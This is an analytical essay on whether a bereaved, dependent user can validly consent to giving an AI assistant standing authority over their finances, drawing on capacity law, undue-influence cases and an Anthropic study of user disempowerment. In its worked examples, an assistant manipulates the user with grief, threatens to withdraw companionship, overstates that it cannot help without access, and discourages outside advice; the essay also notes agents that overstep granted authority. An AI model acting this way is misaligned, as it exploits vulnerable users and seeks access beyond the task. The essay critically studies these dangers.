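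Adding emotion to the test is difficult because emotions also help people decide. Someone who felt nothing about an overdraft would have no reason to deal with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has a principled way to separate good emotional influences from bad ones without first judging the choice, and assessors tend to blame emotion when they dislike the result. A test for unusual emotions might also take decisions away from autistic people who are able to make them.

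Another proposal is to check whether the values behind a choice are the person's own, and whether any new values appeared with an illness. A user who has guarded their savings for forty years and now wants no responsibility for them might fail this test. But a death in the family can give someone good reasons to care about different things. If the user's late spouse did the accounts and the user hates doing them, handing them over may be entirely in character. Acting out of character is probably only a reason to ask more questions.

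### Whether riskier decisions need more capacity

The philosopher James Drane proposed that the required standard should rise with the danger of the patient's choice. Culver and Gert set out Drane's three levels:

| Medical situation | What the patient must be able to do |
|---|---|
| The treatment is safe and beneficial, with few alternatives | Be aware of the situation and agree |
| The diagnosis is doubtful, the treatment is somewhat dangerous or may not work, or there are real alternatives | Understand the risks and outcomes of the options and decide on that basis |
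| The patient's choice is dangerous and seems irrational to doctors and the public | Give reasons that show they have thought through the medical issues and related them to their own values |

Buchanan and Brock (1986) defend a similar scale in *Deciding for Others*. An assessor can wrongly overrule someone who is able to decide, or fail to protect someone who is unable to decide from a bad choice. As the stakes rise, failing to protect the person does more damage, so Buchanan and Brock would require more capacity before accepting the person's choice. On their view, an otherwise healthy patient needs little capacity to accept a safe, life-saving procedure but a great deal to refuse it.

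Courts and clinicians often require greater capacity for riskier decisions. In *Re T* (1992), an English judge held that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required". He also accepted that fatigue, pain and shock can temporarily reduce capacity. Hospital psychiatrists interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* (2022) spoke of "setting the bar" according to risk. One described a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing, who an assessor had found lacked capacity to decide what to eat. After a therapist judged her risk of choking to be lower than they had thought, the psychiatrist found that she had capacity.

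Her case illustrates the critics' worry, because the new information was about the food. The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected in 1991 that under a sliding scale, a patient could be judged able to accept a treatment but unable to refuse it. This seems incoherent, because both choices require weighing the same facts about having the treatment and going without it. Wicclair also feared that assessors would set the standard impossibly high for patients who disagreed with them, and so low for those who agreed that almost anyone would pass.

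Culver and Gert share the objection and argue that anyone competent to consent to a treatment is competent to refuse it. They describe a depressed doctor who refuses treatment for a condition that isn't life-threatening. On Drane's scale he is competent. His condition then becomes dangerous and he refuses again, understanding it as well as his doctors do but giving no reasons. He is now incompetent on Drane's scale, though his mental state has not changed. Culver and Gert would keep the standard for competence the same whatever the risk, and openly overrule the few competent refusals that would lead to death or serious permanent injury and benefit no one. Their approach makes the paternalism visible, but it leaves people with unusual values dependent on what others count as an adequate reason.

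Defenders of the sliding scale have answered Wicclair in several ways. Brock argued that accepting and refusing treatment are separate decisions because patients reach them by different reasoning. This doesn't explain why one should need more ability than the other when both require the same information. Ian Wilks compared the patient to an acrobat of middling skill, who is competent to walk a tightrope with a net but not without one. Critics reply that the net makes the acrobat safer but no more skilled. Pugh (2024) adds in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk* that the comparison fails because walking a tightrope well includes not getting hurt, whereas a person can make a decision that is fully their own and still be badly hurt by it.

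Other replies separate how much ability a person needs from how much evidence of it an assessor should want. Douglas (2022), in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*, argues that the level of capacity required may stay the same while the test for it becomes stricter. Because nobody can measure capacity perfectly, a lenient test will pass some people who lack it and a strict one will fail some who have it. How strict the test is should therefore depend on which mistake would be worse.

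Pugh thinks Douglas underestimates the harm of overruling a capable person, which also grows with the stakes. A higher pass mark would let fewer incapable people decide for themselves, but it would also overrule more capable people. Pugh would keep the pass mark constant and gather better evidence for riskier decisions, which should reduce both kinds of mistake. He adapts an example from the code of practice for the Mental Capacity Act, in which a man named Elliot has agreed to enter a care home, breaks his leg, and then says he won't go back. Nurses worry that he is depressed and confused. A specialist might find that he isn't depressed, and his daughter might know whether he has always wanted to live at home.

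The literature remains divided on whether riskier decisions should require a higher threshold of capacity, an approach known as the sliding scale. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 publications and found that 22 supported a higher threshold, 12 supported only a demand for stronger evidence, and 7 supported neither. Part of the disagreement is about what "capacity" means. Writers who take it to describe only a person's abilities tend to reject the sliding scale, while those who take it to settle who should decide tend to accept it.

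Pugh's position is the most convincing of these for an authority request because it protects a vulnerable user without redefining them as incapable. But better evidence takes time and may be impossible to get at 2 a.m. When it is, someone has to choose which mistake to risk, and that choice is hard to make without Douglas's comparison.

### Granting authority and declining it

In medicine, patients usually have to meet a stricter test of capacity to refuse treatment than to accept it. Douglas explains that this depends on doctors having a duty to offer only treatments they believe are in the patient's interests, and on their being fairly reliable judges of those interests. A patient who lacks capacity and says yes will probably still get something that is good for them.

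That assumption is much less justified when an agent requests authority. The developer may have a commercial interest in broad access, and the agent may ask for more than the task needs. It may also overstep the authority it gets, as agents did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Granting standing authority is therefore usually riskier than refusing it, so the same reasoning calls for a stricter test of a yes. A screen that accepts any tap on "Allow" but shows "Are you sure?" after a refusal applies the stricter test to the answer that is usually safer.

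Wicclair's objection is also much weaker here. When a patient lacks the capacity to refuse an operation, someone else may decide that it should go ahead despite the refusal. If the widowed user refuses, the assistant keeps only its old permissions whether or not the user has capacity, so nobody has to claim that the user is able to decline the request for broader authority but unable to grant it.

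Declining broader authority can harm the user if, for example, their home insurance lapses at midnight, but permission for a single payment would prevent that and is much easier to judge. Revoking existing authority can also do harm, for example by stopping mortgage payments. Even so, a user who says "stop" should not have to pass a test first, since they can usually restore a permission more easily than they can recover money or withdraw a letter.

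The same evidence about a person's capacity can be strong enough for one request and too weak for another, depending on the size of the grant. Suppose that, for a large grant, accepting a yes from someone who lacks capacity would be ten times as bad as rejecting a yes from someone who has it. If *q* is the probability that the user has capacity, accepting is better only when 10(1 − *q*) is less than *q*, so *q* has to be above 10/11, or about 91%. For a small, reversible payment, the two mistakes might be equally bad, and then any probability above 50% would be enough. Real harms are harder to quantify, and rejecting a capable adult's decision because they are grieving is itself a serious wrong.

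### Questions for the widowed user

Suppose that a $180 electricity bill is due in the morning and the current account can't cover it. The user has to decide whether the assistant may pay it from savings, and also whether to grant the standing authority it has asked for. Leaving aside whether software should ask such questions, someone testing the four abilities might ask these:

| Ability | Tonight's bill | Standing authority |
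|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What will the assistant pay, and from which account? | What could it do next month without asking you? Which of those things would be hard to undo? |
| Appreciation | What will paying this do to your own savings? | Do you think it could make a mistake that costs you money? How would you find out? |
| Reasoning | Why pay it tonight and not wait? | Why is this better for you than letting it pay only the household bills, or deciding next week? |
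| Expressing a choice | Do you want it to pay? | Which of the three powers do you want it to have? |

The user might say that $180 will go from savings to the electricity company, that this leaves enough for the month, and that they want to pay now to avoid a late fee. That is a perfectly good decision, even if they are crying when they make it.

The same user might describe standing authority only by saying that the assistant will "fix the overdraft". This could just mean the request was badly worded. Appelbaum advises assessors to make sure patients have had the relevant information before testing them, so the next step is to explain again. The user may then repeat that the assistant could offer to repay a debt that belonged only to their late spouse, but insist that no company would take money from someone so recently widowed. They would have understood the risk without appreciating that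 it applies to them. If they answer every question about alternatives with "I just need it to stop", and change their mind each time the letters come up, those are signs of trouble with reasoning and choice as well.

Culver and Gert observe that a person may be competent to make decisions with immediate consequences but not ones with long-term consequences. This user fits that description. Deciding about the bill means thinking about one payment and tomorrow morning, while granting standing authority means imagining months of actions by an agent they may not be watching, in a life that has just changed completely.

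Another user, just as distressed, could be capable of making both decisions. They might say that they can't face opening envelopes, and that they know a letter could commit them to a debt but worry more about leaving the letters unanswered. They might add that on Sunday their sister will go through everything the assistant has sent. Wanting relief is a reason to delegate, and this user has weighed it against the risk. Being bereaved three weeks ago is not enough reason to reject their consent, because grief is not a diagnosis, and even a diagnosis would not prove that they can't decide.

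Even for the user who failed, the result applies only to that night. Appelbaum recommends looking for correctable causes of incapacity and, where possible, assessing a patient at two different times before concluding that they lack capacity. When fear is the obstacle, the presence of someone they trust may be enough to restore their ability to decide. A hospital sometimes can't wait for that, but here only the $180 bill is urgent, and the user has already shown they can decide about it.

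## When does the agent's own influence invalidate the consent?

A user can have full decision-making capacity and still agree mainly to please the assistant. In variant B of the widowed user's case, the user has confided in the assistant every night for months. When it asks for standing authority, the user may find refusing it as hard as refusing a friend. Courts have decided for more than two centuries when this kind of trust invalidates an agreement, and doctors who want to enrol their own patients in research face a similar problem. The legal and medical rules concern human persuaders, so applying them to an assistant requires some justification.

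### Persuasion, manipulation, undue influence and coercion

Anyone who asks for something influences the answer, and most influence is harmless. One of the judges in the Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992) quoted an earlier judge, who told a jury in 1868 that a person making a will "may be led but not driven". The assistant might lead or drive the widowed user, whose late spouse was called Sam, in four ways:

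| Influence | How it works | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | It gives the user reasons to weigh | "The electricity bill is due tomorrow. Paying it from savings would avoid a late fee." |
| Manipulation | It exploits a weakness to get round the user's judgement | "Sam would hate to see you struggling with this." |
| Undue influence | Pressure or misused trust overbears the user's independent judgement | "You've trusted me with everything else. You don't need to read this or ask your sister." |
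| Coercion | A threat makes refusal cost the user something they are entitled to | "If you say no, I'll stop talking with you at night." |

Even strong persuasion leaves consent valid, while undue influence and coercion invalidate the consent they produce. Manipulation is harder to classify. *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, by DiPaola and Calo, defines it as action taken to exploit a vulnerability for one's own or an institution's interest. This definition covers the influencer's conduct but not how much it affected the decision. Suppose the user decided on Sunday to hand over the bills, and on Tuesday taps "Allow" under a manipulative line about Sam. The company behaved badly by including the line, but the user has probably consented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a milder case, in which a doctor puts the hopeful news at both the beginning and end of a prognosis to make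 it sound better. Whether that invalidates a patient's consent is an open question.

Whether a message is persuasion or undue influence can also depend on how often the agent sends it and on the user's state. One reminder about a late fee is persuasion, but ten in one night to someone too tired to argue may be undue influence, even if all ten are accurate.

### "I cannot keep helping unless you grant access"

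Suppose the assistant writes this sentence to the widowed user. Coercion needs a threat, and philosophers usually measure the threatened loss against either what people have or what they should have. Whether the sentence is a threat therefore depends on what "helping" covers and what the user already has or is owed.

An assistant that says "I cannot help unless you give me more authority" may be stating a plain fact if helping means paying bills from an account it can't reach, just as a surgeon may say she can't operate without a signature. But if the assistant could pay tonight's bill with a one-off approval, the statement misinforms the user about the alternatives, and Lord Donaldson said in *Re T* that misinforming a patient, even innocently, may invalidate their consent. "Cannot" is also inaccurate if the assistant could pay bills without having the power to write to creditors, but the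 company offers the two powers only as a bundle. In that case, the accurate explanation is that the company will not let the assistant pay bills unless the user grants both.

The sentence is an offer if the assistant proposes a new service in return for new access, because a user who refuses keeps the email drafts and the nightly conversations and is no worse off than before. The same sentence is a threat if the company would withdraw those existing services unless the user agrees.

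Cases are harder when what users have differs from what they should have. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop collecting Italian users' data. DiPaola and Calo recount that Luka, apparently in response, ended erotic conversation on the service, which had been a paid feature. Some users had formed romantic attachments and were so distressed that the company posted suicide prevention information. It later restored the feature for customers who had come to rely on it.

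Luka could instead have offered to restore the feature only to users who gave the company access to their inboxes. Accepting would have given users something they lacked that week, so by that baseline the proposal would have been an offer. If the baseline is what they had paid for, it would have been a threat to keep withholding the feature. The second baseline is better, because otherwise a company could turn any threat into an offer by taking the service away first, but using it requires deciding what users are owed. Terms of service may allow a company to end a feature whenever it likes, but someone whom the company has encouraged to confide in its product every night for months arguably has a moral claim to more than the terms provide.

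Most philosophers also hold that a threatened loss must be serious for the threat to count as coercion, whereas doctors generally accept that a threat of even slight pain invalidates consent. The medical standard seems safer here, because losing a chatbot's company would be a nuisance for many people but could be a serious loss for someone bereaved three weeks ago.

An honest sentence can also sound like a threat. When patients are invited into a study by their own doctor, they sometimes fear that their care will suffer if they decline. If the doctor has given them reason to think so, their consent is invalid by the usual standard. Many people think the consent is involuntary even if the doctor has done nothing wrong, because the patient depends on the doctor and can't be sure that declining is safe. The user in variant B may similarly fear that the assistant will become less warm if they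 refuse. A company can remove most of the reason for that fear by telling the user that everything else will continue unchanged, if that is true.

### Miss T and her mother

The best-known English case on influence over a patient began with a road accident on 1 July 1992, when Miss T was about 20 and 34 weeks pregnant. Three days later she was in hospital with severe chest pain, and doctors treated her for pleurisy or pneumonia with oxygen, antibiotics and pethidine, a narcotic painkiller. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness who believed that blood transfusion was a sin. Miss T had never joined the faith. Her parents had separated when she was three, and the court had given her mother custody but forbidden her mother to raise her as a Witness.

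On Sunday 5 July Miss T spent some time alone with her mother. At 5 p.m. she told a nurse that she didn't want a blood transfusion, though nobody had suggested one. That evening she went into labour. Staff moved her by ambulance to the maternity unit, a few hundred yards away, and she was again alone with her mother on the way. Soon after arriving, she told a midwife the same thing. She asked a doctor whether he could use something else instead, such as a sugar solution. He said that other fluids were available, though they carried oxygen less well, and reassured her that transfusions were not often necessary.

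The midwife then produced a refusal form. According to its text, staff had explained that a transfusion might be needed to save the patient's life. Nobody had explained this to Miss T or read her the form. Lord Donaldson said she "simply signed blindly".

Miss T's baby was stillborn, and by Monday night she was in intensive care. The consultant would have given her blood if she hadn't refused it. Her father and her boyfriend went to court. On Wednesday the doctor who had spoken to her told the judge, Ward J, by telephone that she had been drowsy and not fully rational, and Ward J allowed a transfusion. By the full hearing on Friday, the doctor had changed his evidence. Ward J now found that Miss T had been capable of deciding, and that her mother's influence had contributed to the decision without destroying her will. He found that the form was worthless but that her spoken refusals were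 valid. He still allowed transfusions, because she had refused without realising that her life might depend on one, so her refusal didn't cover the emergency.

The Court of Appeal upheld the result but took a different view of the mother's influence. Lord Donaldson thought there was abundant evidence that Miss T had been unfit to decide and that, even if she had been fit, her mother's influence had invalidated her decision. Lady Justice Butler-Sloss did not disturb the finding on capacity, but thought the trial judge had overlooked how little pressure it takes to overbear a patient in that state. Lord Justice Staughton agreed that there had been no valid refusal. He thought it misleading to ask whether a decision was voluntary, since some influence lies behind every decision. In his view, influence invalidates a decision only if it makes the patient depart from her own wishes to an extent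 that the law regards as undue, and he could suggest no more precise test.

Lord Donaldson offered doctors a more usable question, which is whether the patient means what they say or is saying it for a quiet life, to satisfy someone else, or because persuasion has left them unable to think for themselves. In those last three cases, the decision is one "in form only, not in reality". The patient's strength of will and their relationship to the persuader can both be crucial to the answer. Someone who is very tired, in pain or depressed resists pressure much less well, and a parent or spouse can exert much more influence than most people.

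Both suggest a problem in variant B, where the user is exhausted and grieving and the assistant asking is their confidant. Lord Donaldson added that a close relationship combined with religious argument should alert doctors only to the possibility that someone has overborne the patient's will, so neither the time of the request nor the fact that the user confides in the assistant proves that the agreement isn't real. Miss T's mother never told the court what she had said to her daughter, so the judges in *Re T* had to infer it from the timing. A company that keeps the conversations, by contrast, can check whether its assistant repeated the request, misdescribed the alternatives or discouraged the user from asking anyone else, but it can't tell from the transcript whether the user agreed for a quiet life.

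### When courts presume undue influence

Staughton thought that cases about property and contracts were no guide to medical consent, because a wife who guarantees her husband's debts is not in the same position as a patient who needs treatment. The widowed user is deciding about money and letters, so the property and contract cases are probably closer to their situation than *Re T* is. Those cases come from equity, the part of English law that judges developed to stop people from using their legal rights unconscionably.

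The leading modern decision on undue influence is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which mostly concerned wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls described two broad forms of it. In one, a person applies open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. In the other, a person takes unfair advantage of influence they have gained over someone, perhaps without any visible persuasion. People who trust another person to look after their affairs may simply agree to whatever that person proposes.

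Because abuse of trust can leave little evidence, the complainant doesn't have to prove it directly. They normally need to show only that they trusted the other party with their financial affairs, and that the relationship doesn't readily explain the transaction. The court will then infer undue influence unless the other party produces evidence against it. The second requirement excludes ordinary transactions, such as a child's Christmas present to a parent or a client's promise to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees. A transaction that is worse for the vulnerable person needs a stronger explanation.

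Courts presume influence in a few relationships, including those between solicitor and client, doctor and patient, and parent and child. They don't presume it between husband and wife, or normally between bank and customer. An assistant would be a strange addition to these relationships, but variant B doesn't depend on the presumption, because months of nightly confiding are direct evidence of trust.

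The presumption of undue influence can count against people who applied no pressure. *Allcard v Skinner* (Allen, 2022) discusses the 1887 case of a woman who had inherited money from her father and joined an Anglican sisterhood. She accepted its rules of poverty and obedience and gave large sums and railway stock to the Mother Superior. The Court of Appeal found that nobody had pressed her and that the Mother Superior had not used the gifts for personal gain. The judges still presumed undue influence, and gave great weight to the fact that the sisters couldn't seek outside advice without the Mother Superior's consent. The woman lost because she had waited about six years after leaving to ask for her property back (CAUL OER Collective, *Undue influence*).

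A more recent Court of Appeal case, *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), is closer to the widowed user's because it involved standing authority over a bank account. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies who lived alone, had come to depend on a neighbour, Susan Osborn. At a care coordinator's suggestion, he signed a bank mandate that let her draw on his current account. She used it mainly for food and utility bills, and nobody later complained about those payments. He also raised the idea of giving her his savings, and she let the matter drop several times. In September 1999, in hospital after a fall, he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money. They came to £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets, and selling them exposed him to almost £50,000 in tax. She wrote out four cheques to herself and signed the last, for £33,000, under the mandate.

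The trial judge believed that Pritler had meant to make the gift. But Osborn had never told him how much the gift was worth, what he would have left, or that he might owe tax. She had asked only whether he was sure. The Court of Appeal set the gift aside. Sir Martin Nourse stressed that courts act in such cases as a matter of public policy, to prevent abuse of trust, whether or not the recipient did anything wrong. The gift could stand only if Pritler had made it after "full, free and informed thought".

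By analogy, a modest authority to pay household bills hardly calls for explanation, since a tired person has ordinary reasons to want it. Unlimited power to move savings and commit the user to debts does call for explanation, especially when the only pressing problem is a $180 bill. The company's reply that the user suggested the idea wouldn't be enough, since Pritler had suggested his. A second "Are you sure?" screen wouldn't be enough either.

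The other party often tries to rebut the presumption by showing that the complainant had independent advice. Lord Nicholls warned that someone may fully understand a transaction after taking advice and still be under another person's influence. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* reports a later ruling that a solicitor's involvement doesn't always prevent a gift from being set aside, because the advice must free the giver from the influence. In *Allcard* the trial judge gave weight to advice from the woman's brother, a barrister, but the Court of Appeal did not think it was enough.

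The assistant may explain its request better than any solicitor would, but it cannot give the user independent advice on whether to grant that request. A second assistant from the same company would hardly be more independent. A sister who reads through the three powers with the user might provide independent advice, if the user feels able to follow it.

### California's four factors

California gives judges a more detailed list of what to look for. Section 15610.70 defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity (FindLaw, *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*). Judges must consider all four factors on the section's list. According to *Undue Influence* (Quinn and Heisler, 2019), they may find undue influence even when some factors are absent, but the section does not let them find it from an unfair result alone.

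| Factor | Evidence the section mentions | How it might apply in variant B |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's vulnerability | Illness, emotional distress, isolation or dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known | The user is grieving and relies on the assistant, which has read messages that make both obvious |
| The influencer's apparent authority | Status as a fiduciary, family member, care provider, expert or adviser | The assistant holds no such office, but the user treats it as an expert and a confidant |
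| Actions or tactics | Control over information, affection, haste, secrecy, starting a change in property rights, or acting at an inappropriate time | The assistant started the request at 2 a.m., though an overdraft notice had just arrived |
| The fairness of the result | Economic consequences, departure from earlier intentions, and what the victim got in return | Paying the bills is probably fair; accepting a debt that was only Sam's would not be |

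The agent's tactics are the least certain factor in this case. A request that mentioned the overdraft, offered to wait until morning and suggested talking to someone would look quite different from one that urged the user to settle everything tonight.

The section covers financial abuse of elderly and dependent adults, so it wouldn't protect most bereaved people of 45. An older definition, from 1872, still governs contract disputes in California and applies to people of any age. It includes taking a "grossly oppressive and unfair advantage of another person's necessities or distress", as Legislative Intent Service's *California AB 140 of 2013 Expands Elder Financial Abuse Protection* explains.

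The best-known case on haste and bad timing began with a teacher's resignation. Police arrested Donald Odorizzi in June 1964 on charges of homosexual activity. After his release on bail, his superintendent and principal came to his home, according to Quimbee's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*. They told him that he had no time to talk to a lawyer, and that unless he resigned at once they would suspend him and publicise the proceedings, as a statute required. He signed his resignation the day after his arrest, and in July the court dismissed the charges. The appeal court let him sue for undue influence, which, in the passage OutHistory reproduces, it described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment".

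The officials may well have described the statute correctly, so a true statement can be part of undue influence if the speaker uses it to rush a frightened person. An agent's statement "I cannot keep helping unless you grant access" could be true and still be improper if the user reads it at 2 a.m., with the bank's notice open on the screen and nobody awake to ask for advice.

### Patients asked by their own doctor

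Research ethics committees routinely deal with people who have to answer a request from someone they depend on. *Strengths and weaknesses of guideline approaches to safeguard voluntary informed consent* (Dekking, van der Graaf and van Delden, 2014) compares eight sets of guidelines on doctors who recruit their own patients. Some involve another person in the consent process. Under the 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research, someone completely independent of the relationship must seek consent from a dependent patient. Others focus on what the patient is told, especially that refusing or withdrawing will not affect their care. Two of the eight, one Australian and one international, include both safeguards.

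Each safeguard has weaknesses. The independent person is often a research nurse, whose job may depend on recruiting enough patients and who often looks after them later. Patients may also see anyone the doctor sends as part of the doctor's team. The doctor usually learns the answer, so a patient who fears disappointing the doctor still has reason to say yes. Telling patients their rights may not be enough either, because people can know that they are free to leave and still feel unable to. In an HIV trial in Haiti whose participants understood the study well, 11% gave answers that suggested their consent was involuntary, such as that a volunteer makes an irreversible commitment to stay.

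Dekking and colleagues recommend using both safeguards and letting patients bring in a trained counsellor who serves only the patient's interests. They have little evidence that this would work and call for studies. They also argue that dependence does not always amount to undue influence. A patient may reasonably want to hear about a trial from the doctor they trust, and sometimes that doctor is the only person who can explain it.

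Much of this applies to variant B. A permission screen separate from the conversation is like the research nurse in that it may feel more neutral but still comes from the company that wants the answer. Telling users that they will lose nothing by refusing is necessary, but it may not be enough for someone who thinks of the assistant as a friend. The sister, or a debt adviser from a charity, would be closest to the counsellor.

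The assistant doesn't need to know if a user refuses to give it broader authority, so the company could make the request outside the conversation and keep a refusal from the assistant. The user would then have less reason to worry about disappointing it, as long as they knew and believed that it wouldn't find out. A hospital couldn't hide a patient's decision about joining a trial from their doctor in the same way, because the doctor has to know whether the patient has joined in order to treat them properly.

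### Adviser, confidant and beneficiary

The assistant in variant B advises the user about money, listens to them at night, and asks for a power its provider wants it to have. A human who did all three would have an obvious conflict of interest, and here the conflict comes partly from the provider's business.

An assistant that pays the bills and handles the letters is hard to leave. Attachment can also bring in money directly. DiPaola and Calo report that Replika sold a $60 yearly subscription that added voice calls and other features, and the company said about a quarter of users paid for it. Sony sold its first robot dog, Aibo, in the 1990s for its owners to enjoy. A later version cost $2,900 and needed a $300 yearly subscription for the dog to "grow", which gave Sony a reason to keep owners attached. DiPaola and Calo also cite an essay by Judith Donath, who asks for whom a robot dog fetches.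 If the dog shows pleasure in the game, its maker most likely designed it to. The widowed user could likewise ask whom an assistant is serving when it expresses concern about their sleep and then offers to take over their accounts.

These examples are from 2023 or earlier, and they concern companions and toys, which companies sell largely for the relationship they offer. A provider of a general assistant may earn nothing extra from the nightly conversations. A commercial interest also doesn't make a request improper in itself. Solicitors have an interest in their fees, and Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to presume undue influence whenever a client agrees to pay them. The conflict of interest matters most where the authority goes beyond what the user's problem requires, because the provider's interest may then explain the request better than the user's interest does.

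A company's business model can also lead it to manipulate users even if its designers didn't set out to, as DiPaola and Calo observe. Suppose a company tests several wordings of an authority request and keeps the one users accept most often. If that wording is the line about Sam, the company will be exploiting grief although no employee decided to. Experiments would have to show how much such wording influences people, but a company that selects requests only by acceptance rate cannot tell persuasion from manipulation.

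Dekking and colleagues want doctors and research nurses to disclose their interests in a study. A provider could do the same, but a sentence about its revenue would probably have little effect on a user who already trusts the assistant. The assistant would help more by declining to advise on its own request and suggesting that the user ask someone else.

### Whether "undue" and "coercion" are overused

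Some bioethicists think their colleagues use words like "coercion" far too freely. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that coercion requires a threat and that a lack of good alternatives doesn't make an offer coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor person who can get an expensive life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant study. If having no decent alternative made that consent involuntary, a rich patient who must take an equally unpleasant drug or die couldn't consent either, and doctors would have to withhold it. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, American military doctors amputated the limbs of people who would otherwise have died. Operating with those patients' consent was plainly permissible, even though they had no decent alternative.

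The sceptics make a similar complaint about "undue inducement", an offer so attractive that it clouds a person's judgement. Wertheimer and others found that offers do this less often than ethics committees fear. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel has argued that once a committee has rejected studies with unreasonable risks, an attractive payment can't lure anyone into one.

Their case should limit what anyone concludes about variant A. The overdraft has left that user with few good options, but the assistant didn't cause the overdraft, and its offer to pay the bill gives the user another option. Treating the user's consent as coerced because they are desperate would deny help to the people who most need it.

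The argument about desperation is weaker when the asker could easily give the help without the condition. If researchers gave the poor patient the drug whether or not the patient joined the study, the decision to join would be freer. Similarly, the assistant can get one-off approval to pay the $180 and ask for standing authority another day. Emanuel's argument also assumes that someone independent has already reviewed the risks. An ethics committee does this for a drug trial, but an assistant can make its request without any such review.

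Neither argument does much to answer the worry about variant B, because the worry doesn't depend on a threat or an irresistible reward. *Allcard* involved neither, and the court still wanted proof that the woman had decided for herself. Sceptics can fairly insist on a real relationship of trust and a transaction that needs explaining, but courts already require both, and variant B probably has both if the grant is as broad as the one the assistant proposed.

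### Whether software can exert undue influence

Another objection is that a program has no will to impose and no interests to advance. A Victorian judge, whom Butler-Sloss quoted in *Re T*, described undue influence as the influence "of one person over another" and distinguished it from the enthusiasm of someone who is carried away. On this view, the user in variant B has talked themselves into trusting a machine, and their own enthusiasm does not invalidate their consent.

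The same judge made an exception for enthusiasm caused by someone else's undue influence. Companies choose how an assistant talks, what it remembers and when it starts a conversation. People tend to respond to computers socially even when nobody intended it, and designers of companions and voice assistants deliberately build on that tendency. If a company has encouraged a user's trust and its assistant relies on that trust to ask for more authority, the company can't easily dismiss the trust as the user's own folly.

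The assistant's influence can invalidate consent even if the assistant has no interests of its own, because the company has them. The influencer may not even need to gain personally. The Mother Superior in *Allcard* did not, and one of the judges said that courts step in to prevent abuse of such relationships even where nobody has committed a wrongful act. Lord Nicholls's wording in the House of Lords in *Etridge* suggests otherwise, because he wrote of a person who betrays another's trust by preferring their own interests. A company with an honest assistant and no gain from the grant of authority would therefore have a better defence under *Etridge* than under *Allcard*.

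The objection is hardest to answer for free software that a user runs on their own computer, with no company behind it. Nobody would be taking advantage of the user, and a court might find no one to hold responsible. But Lord Donaldson's question is about the person who decides, and it applies whatever the influencer's motives. Miss T's mother was presumably sincere in thinking her daughter's salvation mattered more than a longer life, but her sincerity didn't make the refusal Miss T's own. If the widowed user taps "Allow" only because they can't bear to disappoint the assistant, they haven't made the decision for themselves either, even if the assistant can't feel disappointment.

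## Do AI systems sway distressed and dependent users in practice?

In variant B, a court might infer undue influence from months of nightly confiding and an unusually broad request. Whether distressed or attached people actually yield to AI systems is an empirical question, and since 2024 researchers have studied parts of it through real conversations, experiments with volunteers, and simulated training.

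### Signs of influence in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

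A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could lead to one of these results. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls access to medicines and much of what patients know about their own illness. That control could disempower patients, but whether it does depends on whether the doctor acts in their interests.

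To protect users' privacy, AI models did most of the reading. A small model discarded conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical requests. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential, and for four "amplifying factors" that the researchers expected to go with higher risk. Anthropic published the rates of severe cases in its summary of the study:

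| What the model rated | Severe cases | What "severe" means |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for false beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Potential for inauthentic value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | The user relies on the AI for moral judgements |
| Potential for actions against the user's values | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |
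| Vulnerability | 1 in 300 | The user is in an acute crisis or immediate danger |
| Attachment | 1 in 1,200 | The user's sense of identity depends on the AI |
| Dependence | 1 in 2,500 | The user can't get through the day without the AI |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 3,900 | The user submits to the AI completely |

The widowed user would probably not count as severely vulnerable, because acute distress or a major disruption to someone's life counts as moderate vulnerability. Anthropic's chart shows moderate vulnerability in about 1 in 55 conversations, so users in a similar position may be several times more common than 1 in 300.

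More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a "moderate" and a "severe" rating count as agreement. The rates are therefore best read as rough estimates.

Disempowerment potential generally rose with each of the four factors. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs that the user had been affected also became more common as the factors increased, and this pattern was strongest for attachment and for treating the AI as an authority. These are correlations, and the rating method partly produces some of them. The same model rates both dependence and the potential to act against one's own values from the same words, so a user who asks the AI to make every decision will score highly on both.

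The subject of the conversation mattered too. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 1.2% of those on business and finance, according to Anthropic's chart. An overdraft discussed as a banking problem would fall in the lower-risk group, but the widowed user also talks to the same assistant about the marriage.

In most of these conversations, users asked Claude what to do, what to say or who was right, and Claude usually answered without encouraging them to think it through for themselves. Anthropic concludes that users gave up their judgement voluntarily, without pressure from Claude. The study shows that some people defer to an assistant very readily, but it doesn't show how they respond when an agent asks them for broader authority.

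### Why users liked the riskier conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of potential, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

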